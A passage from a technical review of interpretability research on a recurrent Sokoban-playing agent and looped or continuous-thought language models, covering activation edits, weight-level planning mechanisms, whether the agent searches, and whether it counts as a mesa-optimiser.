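Moving $h$ at right angles to $p$ doesn't change the score, so the shortest move that raises the score to a given value is along $p$. For example, if $h = (1, 2)$, $p = (3, 4)$ and $a = 30$, the current score is 11 and $|p|^2$ is 25, so the edit adds $19/25 = 0.76$ times $p$. This gives $h' = (3.28, 5.04)$, which has a score of 30. If the score had already been 30 or more, the edit would have left $h$ unchanged.

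Bush and colleagues used a simpler edit that adds $p$ itself. In this example it gives $(4, 6)$, with a score of 36. But if the activations had been $(-3, -1)$, the score would only have risen from −13 to 12, and another label might still have scored higher. Taufeeque and colleagues adjusted the size of the edit for each square and also set the scores of the other four labels to zero. They report that they needed this more precise method to see causal effects on standard difficult levels.

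A high target score can push the activations so far from their usual range that the agent moves at random, while a low one may not change the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore tried several targets for each probe and kept the most effective, which was 30 for box directions and 10 for agent directions.

### Steering the agent on hand-made levels

Bush and colleagues built two sets of levels, each level with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. In one set, the agent has to walk to an area that contains all the boxes and targets. In the other, it has to push one box to a distant target. They drew 25 levels for each set and made eight versions of each level by rotation and reflection, for 200 levels per set.

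At every step, they added the probe's "never" vector to the hidden state at the squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had moved in that direction. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random vectors of similar length.

| Edited layer | Walking route, probe vectors | Walking route, random vectors | Box route, probe vectors | Box route, random vectors |
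|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, probably because these levels offer only two sensible routes. Anything that disrupts the short route may send the agent down the long one. The other edits should therefore be judged against this control, and by that comparison the box edits in layer 1 look much less impressive than those in layer 3.

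Bush and colleagues also decoded the plan after four edited steps. In their examples, the arrows traced the whole long route, although they had added the direction vector only to its first square. The network produced the remaining arrows itself, which is good evidence that it uses these arrows in its computation.

### Edits on ordinary levels

Taufeeque and colleagues tested 24,000 data points from the hard Boxoban levels. They edited the square that held the relevant box, target or agent and checked whether the agent acted accordingly.

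| Feature edited | Average success | Best-case success |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direction of a box | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 4.6% | 13.2% |

A box that the agent plans to push left could instead go up, down or right. In the average, each of these three attempts counts separately. In the best case, they count together as one success if at least one of them works without causing an obvious deadlock, a position from which the box can no longer reach a target. The best case uses 8,000 data points, a third as many as the average, which is consistent with grouping the attempts in threes.

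Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-case measure because box edits seemed to work only when the new push would not cause a deadlock. For example, the agent would not push a box against a wall if the box later had to leave that wall to reach its target. An average that includes such pushes would understate how much the agent relies on the edited feature.

However, three attempts will succeed more often than one even if deadlocks cause none of the failures. If each attempt had an independent 49.3 percent chance, at least one of the three would work 87 percent of the time, slightly more than the observed 82.5 percent. The same calculation for agent directions gives 20 percent, close to the observed 20.7 percent. So we can't infer from the gap between the average and the best case how many failures were due to deadlocks. A better test would use a solver to classify the pushes as harmful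 or harmless and compare their success rates.

The agent may also resist edits because changing one square leaves the old route in place on all the others. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that this contradictory information may make the network malfunction. Editing the whole route consistently would help to separate this explanation from the possibility that the network checks the plan against the board. If the agent still resisted only the harmful pushes, checking would be much more likely.

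Agent-direction edits almost always worked for Bush and colleagues but rarely for Taufeeque and colleagues. The levels they used probably explain much of the difference. In the hand-made walking levels, either route leads to the same boxes, so the agent can change its path without changing its plan for the boxes. In an ordinary level, the agent usually has to stand on a particular side of a particular box, so an edit to its path conflicts with its plan for the boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent prioritizes box directions and uses agent directions as secondary guidance. The edits also differed, since only Bush and colleagues marked every square of the unwanted route.

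Successful edits often don't last. In a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues set the box direction for the first four steps, and the agent followed it. When they stopped on the fifth step, the agent found a shorter route and took it instead of finishing the edited one. They saw this in most cases where the edited plan was poor. The DRC receives the board again at every tick, so it can keep correcting a plan that doesn't suit the level. When two routes were equally good, a single edit to the agent's direction on the first step determined which one it took.

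These success rates depend on how well the probe's vector captures the plan. The same group later edited single channels of the network, and those edits succeeded more often.

### The same plan without a recurrent state

Taufeeque and colleagues reported a causal plan in a feedforward ResNet with nine blocks of layers and 3.07 million parameters. A probe for box directions reached an F1 of 84.5 percent on this network, close to the result for the DRC, but their detailed results for the ResNet cover only probe readings, not edits.

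Bush and colleagues trained a ResNet with 24 blocks and ran the same tests on hand-made levels, with the probe vectors multiplied by four. Edits in the first block were very successful for both walking and box routes, although the probes were more accurate in later blocks. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network forms an initial plan early and refines it afterwards, which would make the initial plan the easiest to change.

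The DRC has an advantage over the ResNet because it can keep a plan and continue working on it. The ResNet computes its plan from scratch before every move, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan was no better after several moves than after one. The ResNet solved 59.4 percent of medium levels, while the DRC solved 76.6 percent. Recurrence may explain some of that difference, but the two networks also differ in other ways.

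If changing a vector in Coconut or Huginn changes the answer as predicted, the edit shows that the model uses that vector. It doesn't show that the loop is responsible, because an ordinary transformer might hold the same intermediate result in its layers. To test that, a researcher would need to run the same edit on a comparable model without a loop.

### Swapping intermediate results in CODI

In December 2025, a team of interpretability researchers used activation patching on a CODI model built on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. The model solved 41.6 percent of GSM8K problems with its continuous thoughts and 36.7 percent when answering directly with the same weights, so it was a reasonable choice for the experiment. By contrast, the CODI model that Dilgren and Wiegreffe built on Llama 3.2 1B did slightly better without its thoughts.

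The researchers wrote 20 templates for three-step problems and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10. In one problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 new members, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. Vocabulary projection showed the first intermediate result in the third vector and the second in the fifth. The final answer did not appear in any of the vectors, as expected for a model whose training examples left out the last written step.

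They then replaced one vector at a time with an average of the vectors from other problems. Averaging blurs the details of those problems and keeps what they have in common. The other problems had the same intermediate value as the original problem in one condition, so an 8 replaced an 8, and a different value in the other.

Accuracy stayed the same when the values matched. When they differed, it fell noticeably, but only if the researchers had replaced the third or fifth vector. The result with matching values shows that not every foreign vector confuses the model. As long as the value was right, the model did not need anything else specific to the original vector.

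If the model calculates with the new number, replacing the 16 with a 20 in the recruitment problem should change its answer from 24 to 28. The drop in accuracy doesn't show that this happens. The researchers changed the fifth vector and counted how often the model gave the answer that the new value implied. The model gave that answer much more often than with the original vector or a random one, but still not very often. The researchers point out that they changed only one vector, while the question still led to the original answer.

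To test how well the model could answer from its thoughts without the question's numbers, the researchers averaged the activations on each question over 50 versions with different numbers. This removed the numbers but kept the structure of the problem, and the model then almost never answered correctly. Putting the original thoughts back raised accuracy to about 20 percent, compared with 55 percent for the intact question. Averaged thoughts with the right intermediate values raised accuracy just as much, while thoughts with the wrong values did not raise it.

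This is clear evidence that the model uses the numbers in its thoughts, at least on these problems. But every problem had two intermediate values in known positions. With a less regular problem, a researcher might not know which vector to change or what to replace it with.

### Removing, nudging and transplanting thoughts

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained Coconut and CODI versions of larger models (Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B), each with six continuous thoughts. They report a single set of figures for their main causal results and do not say which model it comes from.

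| Edit | Answers that changed | Average change in log-probability of the target answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first thought | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Turn an early thought towards one that supports the answer | 21.5% | +0.85 |
| Move an early thought one gradient step towards the correct answer | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Transplant all thoughts from another problem | 2.5% | −0.05 |
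| Transplant written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% | −4.51 |

The first two rows give little support for Chang and colleagues' conclusion that the early thoughts are critical. Without any thoughts, the model still gives the same answer almost nine times out of ten. Keeping the first thought prevents about a fifth of the changes in answer, which is close to the one sixth expected if all six thoughts mattered equally.

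The targeted edits had more effect than removing the thoughts. The gradient step multiplied the probability of the target answer by about 2.8 on average. But to calculate that step, the researcher has to know the correct answer and find the direction that makes it more likely. The result shows that an early thought can influence the answer, but not that the model normally uses the thought this way.

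Chang and colleagues also argue that transplanted thoughts carry a reasoning plan from one problem to another, but their evidence is weak. They rely on a directional score, which was 48.3 percent for thoughts and 30.0 percent for written reasoning. If the score measures how often the probability moved towards the other problem's answer, 48.3 percent is no better than chance. If it counts only the answers that changed, it covers about 1.2 percent of all cases for thoughts and 28.5 percent for written reasoning.

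The paper then tries several kinds of edit to improve accuracy. One moves the last thoughts towards the representations that the model forms when it writes out its reasoning. The paper tests the edits on three sets of arithmetic problems (GSM8K, GSM-Hard and SVAMP) and on StrategyQA, which requires common sense. Accuracy improved in all 120 comparisons, by between 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points. The largest improvement was for Coconut on Qwen3-8B, which rose from 50.4 to 52.2 percent on GSM8K, or about 24 more problems out of 1,319.

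Such consistent gains are unlikely to be pure chance, but their cause is unclear. The paper does not compare the edits with random edits of the same size. For Coconut on Qwen3-8B, it lists identical accuracies for the test problems and the validation problems used to choose the settings, so the two sets may not have been separate. The largest gain also came from the gradient edit, which the paper defines in terms of the correct answer. It is odd that such an edit changes 24.1 percent of answers in one experiment but adds at most 1.8 points to accuracy in another.

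### How strong the evidence is on each side

The causal evidence is stronger for the Sokoban agent than for language models. Two groups edited separately trained networks and changed specific pushes, not just the final result. One group used random vectors as a control, and the other tested thousands of positions from ordinary levels. The CODI experiment has the best control of all, because it swaps in a vector that carries the same value but comes from another problem. However, it covers only one small language model and one kind of problem. Chang and colleagues tested larger models on a wider range of tasks, but they found smaller effects and used weaker controls.

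From the agent's results alone, one could have predicted fairly well that edits to a decodable intermediate result in CODI would change the outcome in the right direction, but would often fail because the original input was still available. The agent can see the board and replan, while CODI can look back at the question. This gives only modest support for using the agent as a model organism, though, because the ResNet also responded to edits of its plan. The result may therefore be more about trained networks in general than about recurrent ones.

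The agent's results would have poorly predicted the size of the effect in the language model. A box edit on an ordinary level worked about half the time, whereas when Chang and colleagues removed every continuous thought, only about a tenth of the answers changed.

### What a failed edit can mean

The simplest explanation for a failed edit is that the network doesn't use the feature. This may be why edits in Sokoban rarely changed which box the agent pushed next, even though a probe could predict it fairly well. The order of the boxes might follow from the map of routes, without the network storing it separately.

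The edit may also have been made in the wrong layer. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC with nine layers and one tick per move. Their probes decoded box plans somewhat better from layer 8 than from layer 6, but edits to the box route worked much better in layer 6. Bush and colleagues suggest that several layers represent the plan but only layer 6 can change it. A researcher who edited only the layer where probes worked best might have wrongly concluded that the plan had little influence.

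Reading the hidden state again after the edit can help tell these cases apart. If the old plan has returned by the next tick, the network has overwritten the edit, and the researcher needs to repeat it or change more squares. If the new plan is still there but the agent doesn't follow it, the network may not use the feature, or may be acting on another copy of the plan.

The same check would be useful for continuous thoughts. After changing the third thought in CODI, a researcher could project the later thoughts to see whether they follow from the new number or the old one. If they still follow from the old number, the model has probably recovered that number from the question. Editing the question's activations as well would show whether the thought matters when the model has no other source for the number.

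## Reading the algorithm from the weights

Editing a hidden state shows how the network behaves in the positions tested. The weights are the same in every position, so an account of what they compute should also apply to untested levels. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) worked out a large part of the Sokoban agent's algorithm from its weights. A version of the paper appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

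They began by finding out which parts of the network they could ignore. They replaced the cell state and each of the gates in turn with its average value. Without the cell state from the previous move, the network's solve rate fell by 21 percent. Without the forget gate, it fell by less than 3 percent. When they averaged any other gate, or the outputs $h$, the network could not solve a single level. With $u$ for the proposed new content, $i$ for the input gate and $o$ for the output gate, the update is therefore close to

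$$h' \approx o \odot \tanh\big(\mu + i \odot \tanh(u)\big)$$

where the constant $\mu$ takes the place of the old cell state. Most of what the network carries from one move to the next passes through the outputs, which 3 by 3 kernels read at the following tick. But a loss of 21 percent is not trivial, so the simplification leaves something out.

### Path channels

Each of the network's 96 channels is a grid with one number per square. Taufeeque and colleagues watched every channel during play, guessed its purpose and tested the guess. In some channels, a high number at a square means that a box on that square will later move in a particular direction. Others mark the agent's later moves in the same way, and some combine several directions. All of these are called *path channels*. A route appears in them as a line of neighbouring squares, each marked with the direction that leads to the next.

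| Group | What a high activation marks | Channels |
|---|---|---:|
| Box movement | The direction in which a box will leave the square | 20 |
| Agent movement | The direction in which the agent will leave the square | 10 |
| Combined path | Two or more of these directions together | 29 |
| Next action, local | The coming move, at the agent's square | 4 |
| Next action, pooled | The coming move, at every square | 4 |
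| Entity | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | Unknown | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels, and the other 37 channels hold mostly short-term information.

Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, while others cover steps 10 to 50. The network needs both when two boxes have to cross the same square. Suppose the first box will cross going right and the second will cross later going down. A long-term "down" channel is active at that square well before the first box arrives. After the first box has gone right, the activation moves into the short-term "down" channels. The hidden state can therefore store more than the one arrow per square that a plan probe reads from it, as long as the boxes cross the square at different times.

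### How a route forms

Taufeeque and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a level in which a box has two equally good routes to a target, down then right, or right then down.

The encoder, which turns the picture of the board into numbers, starts the routes. It has no nonlinear steps, so Taufeeque and colleagues could combine its weights with the gates' weights into single kernels that each cover 9 by 9 squares. In a first-layer "down" channel, for example, the kernel activates squares below a box, where a push down would take the box, and squares above a target, from which a push down would move a box towards the target. The corresponding "right" kernel is an exception, because it starts routes only at the squares of the agent and the boxes. By the second tick, both routes are faintly visible, and the "down" and "right" channels are about equally active at the box's square.

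*Plan extension kernels* then lengthen these segments at each tick. Leaving out the gates, and writing $a_x$ for the "right" activation in column $x$, their effect is roughly

$$a'_x = a_x + w_f\,a_{x-1} + w_b\,a_{x+1}$$

The forward weight $w_f$ adds the next square on the right to a route that starts at the box, and the backward weight $w_b$ adds the next square on the left to a route that starts at the target. Separate turn kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, so a route can turn. Their weights are smaller, so a route tends to continue straight until something stops it.

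On their own, these kernels would extend a route past the target or into an obstacle. The encoder and the channels that mark targets prevent this by adding negative values at those squares.

The network still has to choose between the two routes. At each square, the short-term box channels strengthen themselves and weaken one another, which Taufeeque and colleagues call a winner-takes-all mechanism. Suppose "down" has activation $d$ and "right" has $r$, and each channel keeps a share $s$ of its own activation and loses a share $k$ of its rival's:

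$$d' = s\,d - k\,r, \qquad r' = s\,r - k\,d$$

Each pass then multiplies the difference between them by $s+k$ and their sum by $s-k$. By the end of training, the average weights for self-reinforcement and mutual suppression were about 0.5 and 0.2, so the difference grows relative to the sum by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, per pass. A 2 percent lead would become total dominance in about five passes. This calculation ignores the gates and the neighbouring squares, but in the example level the network settles on "down" about four ticks after both routes become visible. "Down" wins because its channel reinforces itself slightly more strongly.

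When Taufeeque and colleagues set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active, which confirms that these kernels select one route over the other. The winner-takes-all pattern appeared in the weights after about 19 million training steps, less than 1 percent of the total. That fits the earlier finding that most of the benefit of extra thinking time appeared within 70 million steps.

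The network then turns the chosen box route into a move. To push a box down, the agent must stand on the square above it, and one agent-movement channel copies a box-movement channel, shifted up by one square. The agent-movement channels extend the agent's route to the pushing position in much the same way. The local next-action channels pick out the move at the agent's square, the pooled ones spread it across the board, and the output layer reads it from there.

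### How the network abandons a route

The extension kernels propagate negative values as well as positive ones. When a route runs into an obstacle, the negative value there spreads back along the route through the backward kernel and erases it square by square. A negative value near the start spreads forward. Once the failed route is erased, it no longer suppresses the alternatives, so another direction can take over at the last junction.

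Taufeeque and colleagues observed this in a 20 by 20 level where the first route from a box led to a dead end. Negative values from the dead end removed the route, a path to the right became active at an earlier junction, and that path joined the one growing back from the target. When they reran the level with the values at the wall forced to be positive, the network kept the failed route and tried to connect it to the target through the wall.

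They repeated the intervention across 512 levels, looking for squares where the activation of a planned move fell by more than half in one step, just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Forcing the neighbour to be positive prevented the fall in 85.1 percent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 percent for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the winner-takes-all mechanism, which also produces negative values in short-term channels. Since they selected cases that already looked like backtracking, these percentages measure how often the negative neighbour caused the fall, not how often the agent backtracks.

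### Removing memory and editing channels

If the path channels store the plan, erasing their stored information should do more harm than erasing that of other channels. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues ran the network at each step on the previous observation, starting from an empty hidden state, and overwrote one group of channels with the result. This removed anything those channels had accumulated over earlier steps and left only what the network could compute in a single step.

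| Channels that lost their stored state | Fall in solve rate, medium levels |
|---|---:|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The second row is the important control, because overwriting 59 channels would probably do more damage than overwriting 37, whatever they contained. When the number of channels was equal, losing stored state from path channels did four times as much harm as losing it from other channels. Losing it from the other channels still did a little harm, so the network stores more than the plan.

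Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the channels according to their labels to change the action the agent was about to take. They counted an edit as a success if the agent took any of the alternative actions they aimed for. The table compares these results with the best-case results for edits based on probes.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---:|
| Next-action channels, pooled | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, local | 98.9% |
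| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for box directions | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent directions | 20.7% |

The near-perfect scores are the least surprising because the output layer takes the next move almost directly from those channels. The movement channels are a better test because their influence has to pass through the rest of the mechanism. For boxes, the improvement over the probe is small, and the margins of error overlap. For agent directions, the improvement is large, but edits to the channels still fail nearly half the time. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that these channels affect behaviour only when the agent is not pushing a box, and their test included moves when it was.

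### What the account leaves out

The most obvious gap is the 21 unlabeled channels. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as not very useful in one part of the paper, but elsewhere say that they are sometimes important and seem to be used on harder levels. They call these channels heuristics and are confident that they influence moves only through the short-term path channels, because several short-term channels predict the next action almost perfectly. That doesn't rule out a second route to the output on the few moves where the prediction fails.

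A separate check suggests that the unlabelled channels also contain information about the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from 17 features: five visible on the board, such as boxes and empty targets, and 12 that describe future moves. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 66.4 percent for box-movement channels, 48.0 percent for combined path channels and 40.2 percent for unlabelled ones. So these features predict the unlabelled channels almost as well as they predict channels that the paper counts as understood. The paper states that the visible features alone gave correlations below 20 percent for every channel. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that some channels mark targets, because targets are visible.

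Taufeeque and colleagues also list behaviour they can't explain. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another, and returns to the first, which saves walking. They don't know how the network decides when to switch. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can also change the plan for no apparent reason. The first gap is more serious, because the levels that benefit from thinking time are often those where the agent would otherwise place its first box too early. The kernels explain how each box gets a route, but not fully how the network decides which box goes first.

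To check four other networks, Taufeeque and colleagues used a rule that labelled a channel if it predicted the corresponding moves well enough. On the original network, the rule found the hand-labelled movement channels with an F1 of 73.7 percent. In each of the other four, it found 28 to 36 movement channels, including both long-term and short-term ones.

All four networks had similar plan extension kernels, and most had the winner-takes-all pattern. This is good evidence that the same training tends to produce the same general algorithm, but it comes from comparing weights and predictions, not from the memory tests and edits described above, which concern the original network.

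### Levels larger than any in training

A second test is whether the account predicts the agent's behavior outside the training conditions. The agent's convolutional layers can process a board of any size, but its output layer accepts only the 100 squares of the training levels. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced that layer, which has about 800,000 weights, with small probes that read the next move from each square and combined the results. The replacement matched the original layer on 77.9 percent of moves in medium levels.

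They tested this modified agent on puzzles that people had designed:

| Size of level | Levels solved |
|---|---:|
| Within the original 10 by 10 limit | 221 of 486 (45%) |
| Larger in one dimension | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Larger in both dimensions | 64 of 484 (13%) |

The 45 percent in the first row is a rough baseline, because those levels are no larger than the ones in training. Even at that size, human-designed puzzles can have more boxes and unfamiliar layouts, and the substitute output layer makes its own mistakes. Extra size lowers the agent's success rate a good deal further. Still, a network that had only memorised patterns for a 10 by 10 board would probably not have solved 64 levels that were larger in both dimensions.

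The zig-zag corridors are more revealing because they present no strategic difficulty, yet the agent fails on them from 16 by 16 upwards, however long it thinks. It fails because the activation in its path channels fades as a route gets longer, and on a large board it disappears before the two ends meet. During training, the network only needed routes that fitted on a small board, so there was no training pressure to make the kernels stronger.

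If each extension passes on 80 percent of the previous square's activation, the signal after 15 squares is $0.8^{15}$, or about 3.5 percent of its original strength. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 raises the share passed on to 96 percent, and 54 percent of the signal survives. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises the share to 112 percent, so activations grow as they spread, including those on bad routes. The 80 percent figure is illustrative, but the example shows why a small change in the weights can have a large effect and why a larger change can be harmful.

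Taufeeque and colleagues found the same pattern in the real network. When they scaled up the kernels that update the hidden state, multiplying them by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25. It also solved the dead-end level at 40 by 40, whereas without the scaling it had solved that level at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30. With a factor of 1.4, the plan for the 40 by 40 level got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere on the board became chaotic. On much larger levels, the signal faded again even with the stronger kernels.

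This is some of the best evidence for their account, because the account led them to a simple repair for a known failure. But the account is incomplete. If the path channels' kernels alone extended the plan, scaling only those kernels should have been enough, yet it did not work as well when they tried it.

### Does the network search?

In their probe readings, Bush and colleagues saw routes growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They suggested that the agent was performing a bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at once and stops when the two searches meet.

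Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) said with low confidence that the agent does not search. They defined search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the one with the highest value. Their probe had failed to find a value for each plan, and the number of thinking steps a level needed was unrelated to the number of positions A* examined while solving it.

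Neither result is strong evidence. A* keeps track of whole board positions, and different levels could be hard for a network that searches in some other way. The probe could have failed because the network stores value in a form that the probe could not detect. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledged that the agent might be searching with a different heuristic.

Their later work on the weights showed that the agent can represent two plans at the same time, which the 2024 paper had found no sign of. In the level with two equally good routes, both are active for several ticks before one suppresses the other. So the network generates competing partial plans and selects one, which satisfies two parts of the 2024 definition.

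Evaluation is the difficult part. Taufeeque and colleagues now argue that the path activations serve as a value function, a measure of how good each option is. Activation spreads along a route, falls when the route hits an obstacle, and determines which route the network keeps. But this measure does not match the reward, because the step penalty makes a shorter route worth more and the activations do not reflect the length of a plan.

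Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated this by writing two unfinished routes into the hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both routes were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer one because that route reached the target with a stronger activation. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter route was two squares short, the network chose the shorter one. In normal play, the network usually finds short routes because all routes grow at about the same speed, so the shortest tends to connect first.

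Breadth-first search finds short routes for the same reason. It extends every route one step at a time and stops when one reaches the goal, without estimating how good any route is. The 2024 definition would exclude it, although textbooks treat it as a standard search algorithm. So the agent's lack of an accurate value function is a weak reason to deny that the agent searches.

A better reason is that it seems to lack a representation of the board as it would look after several pushes. Classical search moves from one imagined position to the next, so it can discover that pushing one box will block another. The Sokoban network plans a separate route for each box. Its kernels encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, which is a small part of a full model of the game. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge this difference, though they still call the kernels a transition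 model.

The evidence supports the narrower claim that the agent finds routes on a grid by a process much like bidirectional breadth-first search, with a way to abandon dead ends. Nobody has shown that it searches through possible states of the whole puzzle. The work on the weights does answer a reader of *Pacing outside the box*, FAR.AI's announcement of its replicated agent, who asked whether extra time merely gave the network more layers in which to extract features from the current board. In the levels where researchers have followed the process, the network spends the extra ticks lengthening routes, removing failed ones and settling conflicts between them, which is more specific than general feature extraction.

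### Is it a mesa-optimiser?

Whether the agent searches also affects the larger claim that it is a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues introduced this term in 2019 for systems that pursue learned goals through internal reasoning. *Pacing outside the box* presented the Sokoban agent as the first clear-cut example to study. In their later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues state outright that the agent settles whether agentic mesa-optimisers exist.

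Their case is reasonable, because nobody built a planner into the network, but it learned to construct routes, drop the ones that fail and choose among the rest. They also argue that what the network selects for differs from its reward, since the path activations do not reflect the penalty for each step. In the test with two routes, the network chose the one that needed six more pushes, which would have lost it 0.6 points. They describe this difference from the reward as benign.

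The same reader of *Pacing outside the box* pointed out that Hubinger and colleagues require an optimiser to search internally through a space of possibilities. The agent qualifies if building and pruning routes on a grid counts as search. A stricter definition would require it to compare the outcomes of whole plans, and there is no evidence that it does.

An optimiser also needs an objective, and this network may not represent one separately from its method. The encoder starts routes at targets, and other weights stop them there. Together these weights send boxes to targets without any part of the network having to score how well a plan does this. The preference for whichever route connects first is probably a side effect of how activation spreads, so it is a weak example of a learned goal that differs from the reward.

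An older FAR.AI result shows how little a system might need to qualify as a learned optimiser. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a small network that marks dead ends in a maze and works back from them until only the path between two points is left. The post calls the network technically a learned optimiser because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is too limited to tell us much about more capable mesa-optimisers. The Sokoban agent does considerably more, handling several boxes and changing its plans, but its range of goals is hardly wider.

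An experiment on the target channels could strengthen the claim. Researchers could mark an ordinary square as a target in those channels and test whether the agent plans a sensible route for a box to that square from anywhere on the board. If it does, the agent has a representation of the goal that works independently of its route-finding. Researchers could then investigate whether training ever produces a network whose internal targets differ from the real ones. Mesa-optimisers are a safety concern because of this kind of failure, though nothing so far suggests that this agent has it.

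### Fixed points in looped language models

The closest work on looped language models tests whether the hidden state settles down over successive loops. A state that another loop would leave unchanged is called a fixed point.

A loop usually contains several layers, and reaching a fixed point does not mean that all of them produce the same state. Take a loop with two layers, $B_1$ and $B_2$, and a fixed point $X$, so that $B_2(B_1(X)) = X$. If $Y = B_1(X)$ is the state between the layers, then

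$$B_1(B_2(Y)) = B_1(X) = Y$$

So $Y$ is also a fixed point of a loop that starts after the first layer. The state goes from $X$ to $Y$ and back to $X$ on every loop.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, looked for such cycles in Huginn, Ouro 1.4B, Parcae (770 million parameters), and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model. They ran each model on 256 arithmetic problems and used the state after 128 loops to approximate the fixed point. Three of the models approached it within a few loops, but Ouro kept drifting.

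As the state settles, the model's attention must settle too, because each layer applies the same weights to nearly the same input. Blayney and colleagues proved that the change in a layer's attention pattern is at most a constant times the change in its input. Over eight loops, each layer's attention was most similar to its own attention in other loops, even in Ouro.

Blayney and colleagues then asked what the layers do during each cycle. Earlier research had found that ordinary transformers go through *stages of inference*, in which early layers mostly mix information between tokens and late layers refine the prediction of the next word. They measured mixing by calculating how evenly a layer spreads its attention over the preceding tokens. In looped models, the stages repeat on every loop. Ouro's profile resembles that of ordinary Llama models, although its developers trained it from scratch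 with loops. In the converted Llama, the layers before and after the loop handle the first and last stages, while the loop repeats the middle ones. Huginn's profile doesn't match that of any ordinary model they compared it with, perhaps because it normalises its hidden state so often.

We can infer little from convergence alone about how a trained model reasons, even though a repeated cycle could be evidence of an algorithm that improves an answer a little on each pass. Blayney and colleagues also found fixed points in 12-layer models with random weights, which have learned nothing. Under most designs, these models settled if they received the input again on every loop, but they never settled without it.

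Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, measured convergence separately for each token. They treated a token in Huginn as settled once its hidden state changed by less than 2 percent per loop and stayed below that level. Tokens in the same text settled after different numbers of loops, and later tokens sometimes settled before earlier ones. The correlation between a token's position and the number of loops it took to settle was only 0.14. The slow tokens may be harder for the model to work out, but measuring how much the hidden state changes doesn't show what those changes accomplish.

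Huang and colleagues also found that small changes in training can determine whether a model settles. They trained models with five loops and then ran them with 64. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by more than 25 percent in models trained by backpropagating through all five loops, but by at most 2 percent in those trained by backpropagating through only the last two. Two models could have very different dynamics because of this choice, which developers make mainly to save memory.

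### How much less these studies recover

For the Sokoban agent, a researcher can identify a number in the hidden state that represents pushing a box right from a particular square, find the weights that pass this information to the next square, and predict the effect of cutting them. The studies of looped language models describe much broader patterns, such as how widely a layer spreads its attention. They don't show how the model represents an intermediate result, which weights turn one result into the next, or how the model recovers from a mistake. At that level of detail, a researcher could say that the Sokoban agent's layers play consistent roles on every tick and that its state settles after a few steps, but nothing about boxes or routes.

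The difference is clearest when researchers change the loop itself. Taufeeque and colleagues could explain why stronger kernels would help the agent on larger boards. In *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models* (2026), Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues removed the step in which Ouro rescales its hidden state between loops. On a logic task with two possible answers, the 2.6-billion-parameter model normally scored 64.2 percent at four loops. Without the rescaling, it scored 5.8 percent at three loops and zero from four onwards, because it no longer gave either answer.

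Viakhirev and colleagues then trained small models without this step from the start. These models did at least as well as models with it. The researchers concluded that the loop has to work the same way at inference as it did in training, and that Ouro doesn't need the rescaling itself. This is useful to know about looped models in general, but it doesn't show which calculation Ouro used to solve the logic problems, or which part of it the change destroyed.

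The agent's algorithm suggests an experiment that doesn't require a full account of the weights. The test with two unfinished routes showed that the agent's final plan can depend on where it started, because the winner-takes-all mechanism can settle on either route for the same board. Huang and colleagues assume the opposite for a language model in their mathematical argument for taking shortcuts, namely that each loop brings different states closer together until they reach the same endpoint. Huginn begins every calculation from random noise, so a researcher could give it a problem with two valid solutions and run it from many starting states. If it always reached the same endpoint, it would be unlikely to choose between solutions as the agent chooses between routes. If it reached two distinct endpoints, each matching one of the solutions, that would be a good place to start looking for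 the weights responsible for the choice.

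## Comparisons that separate scale, language training and breadth of task

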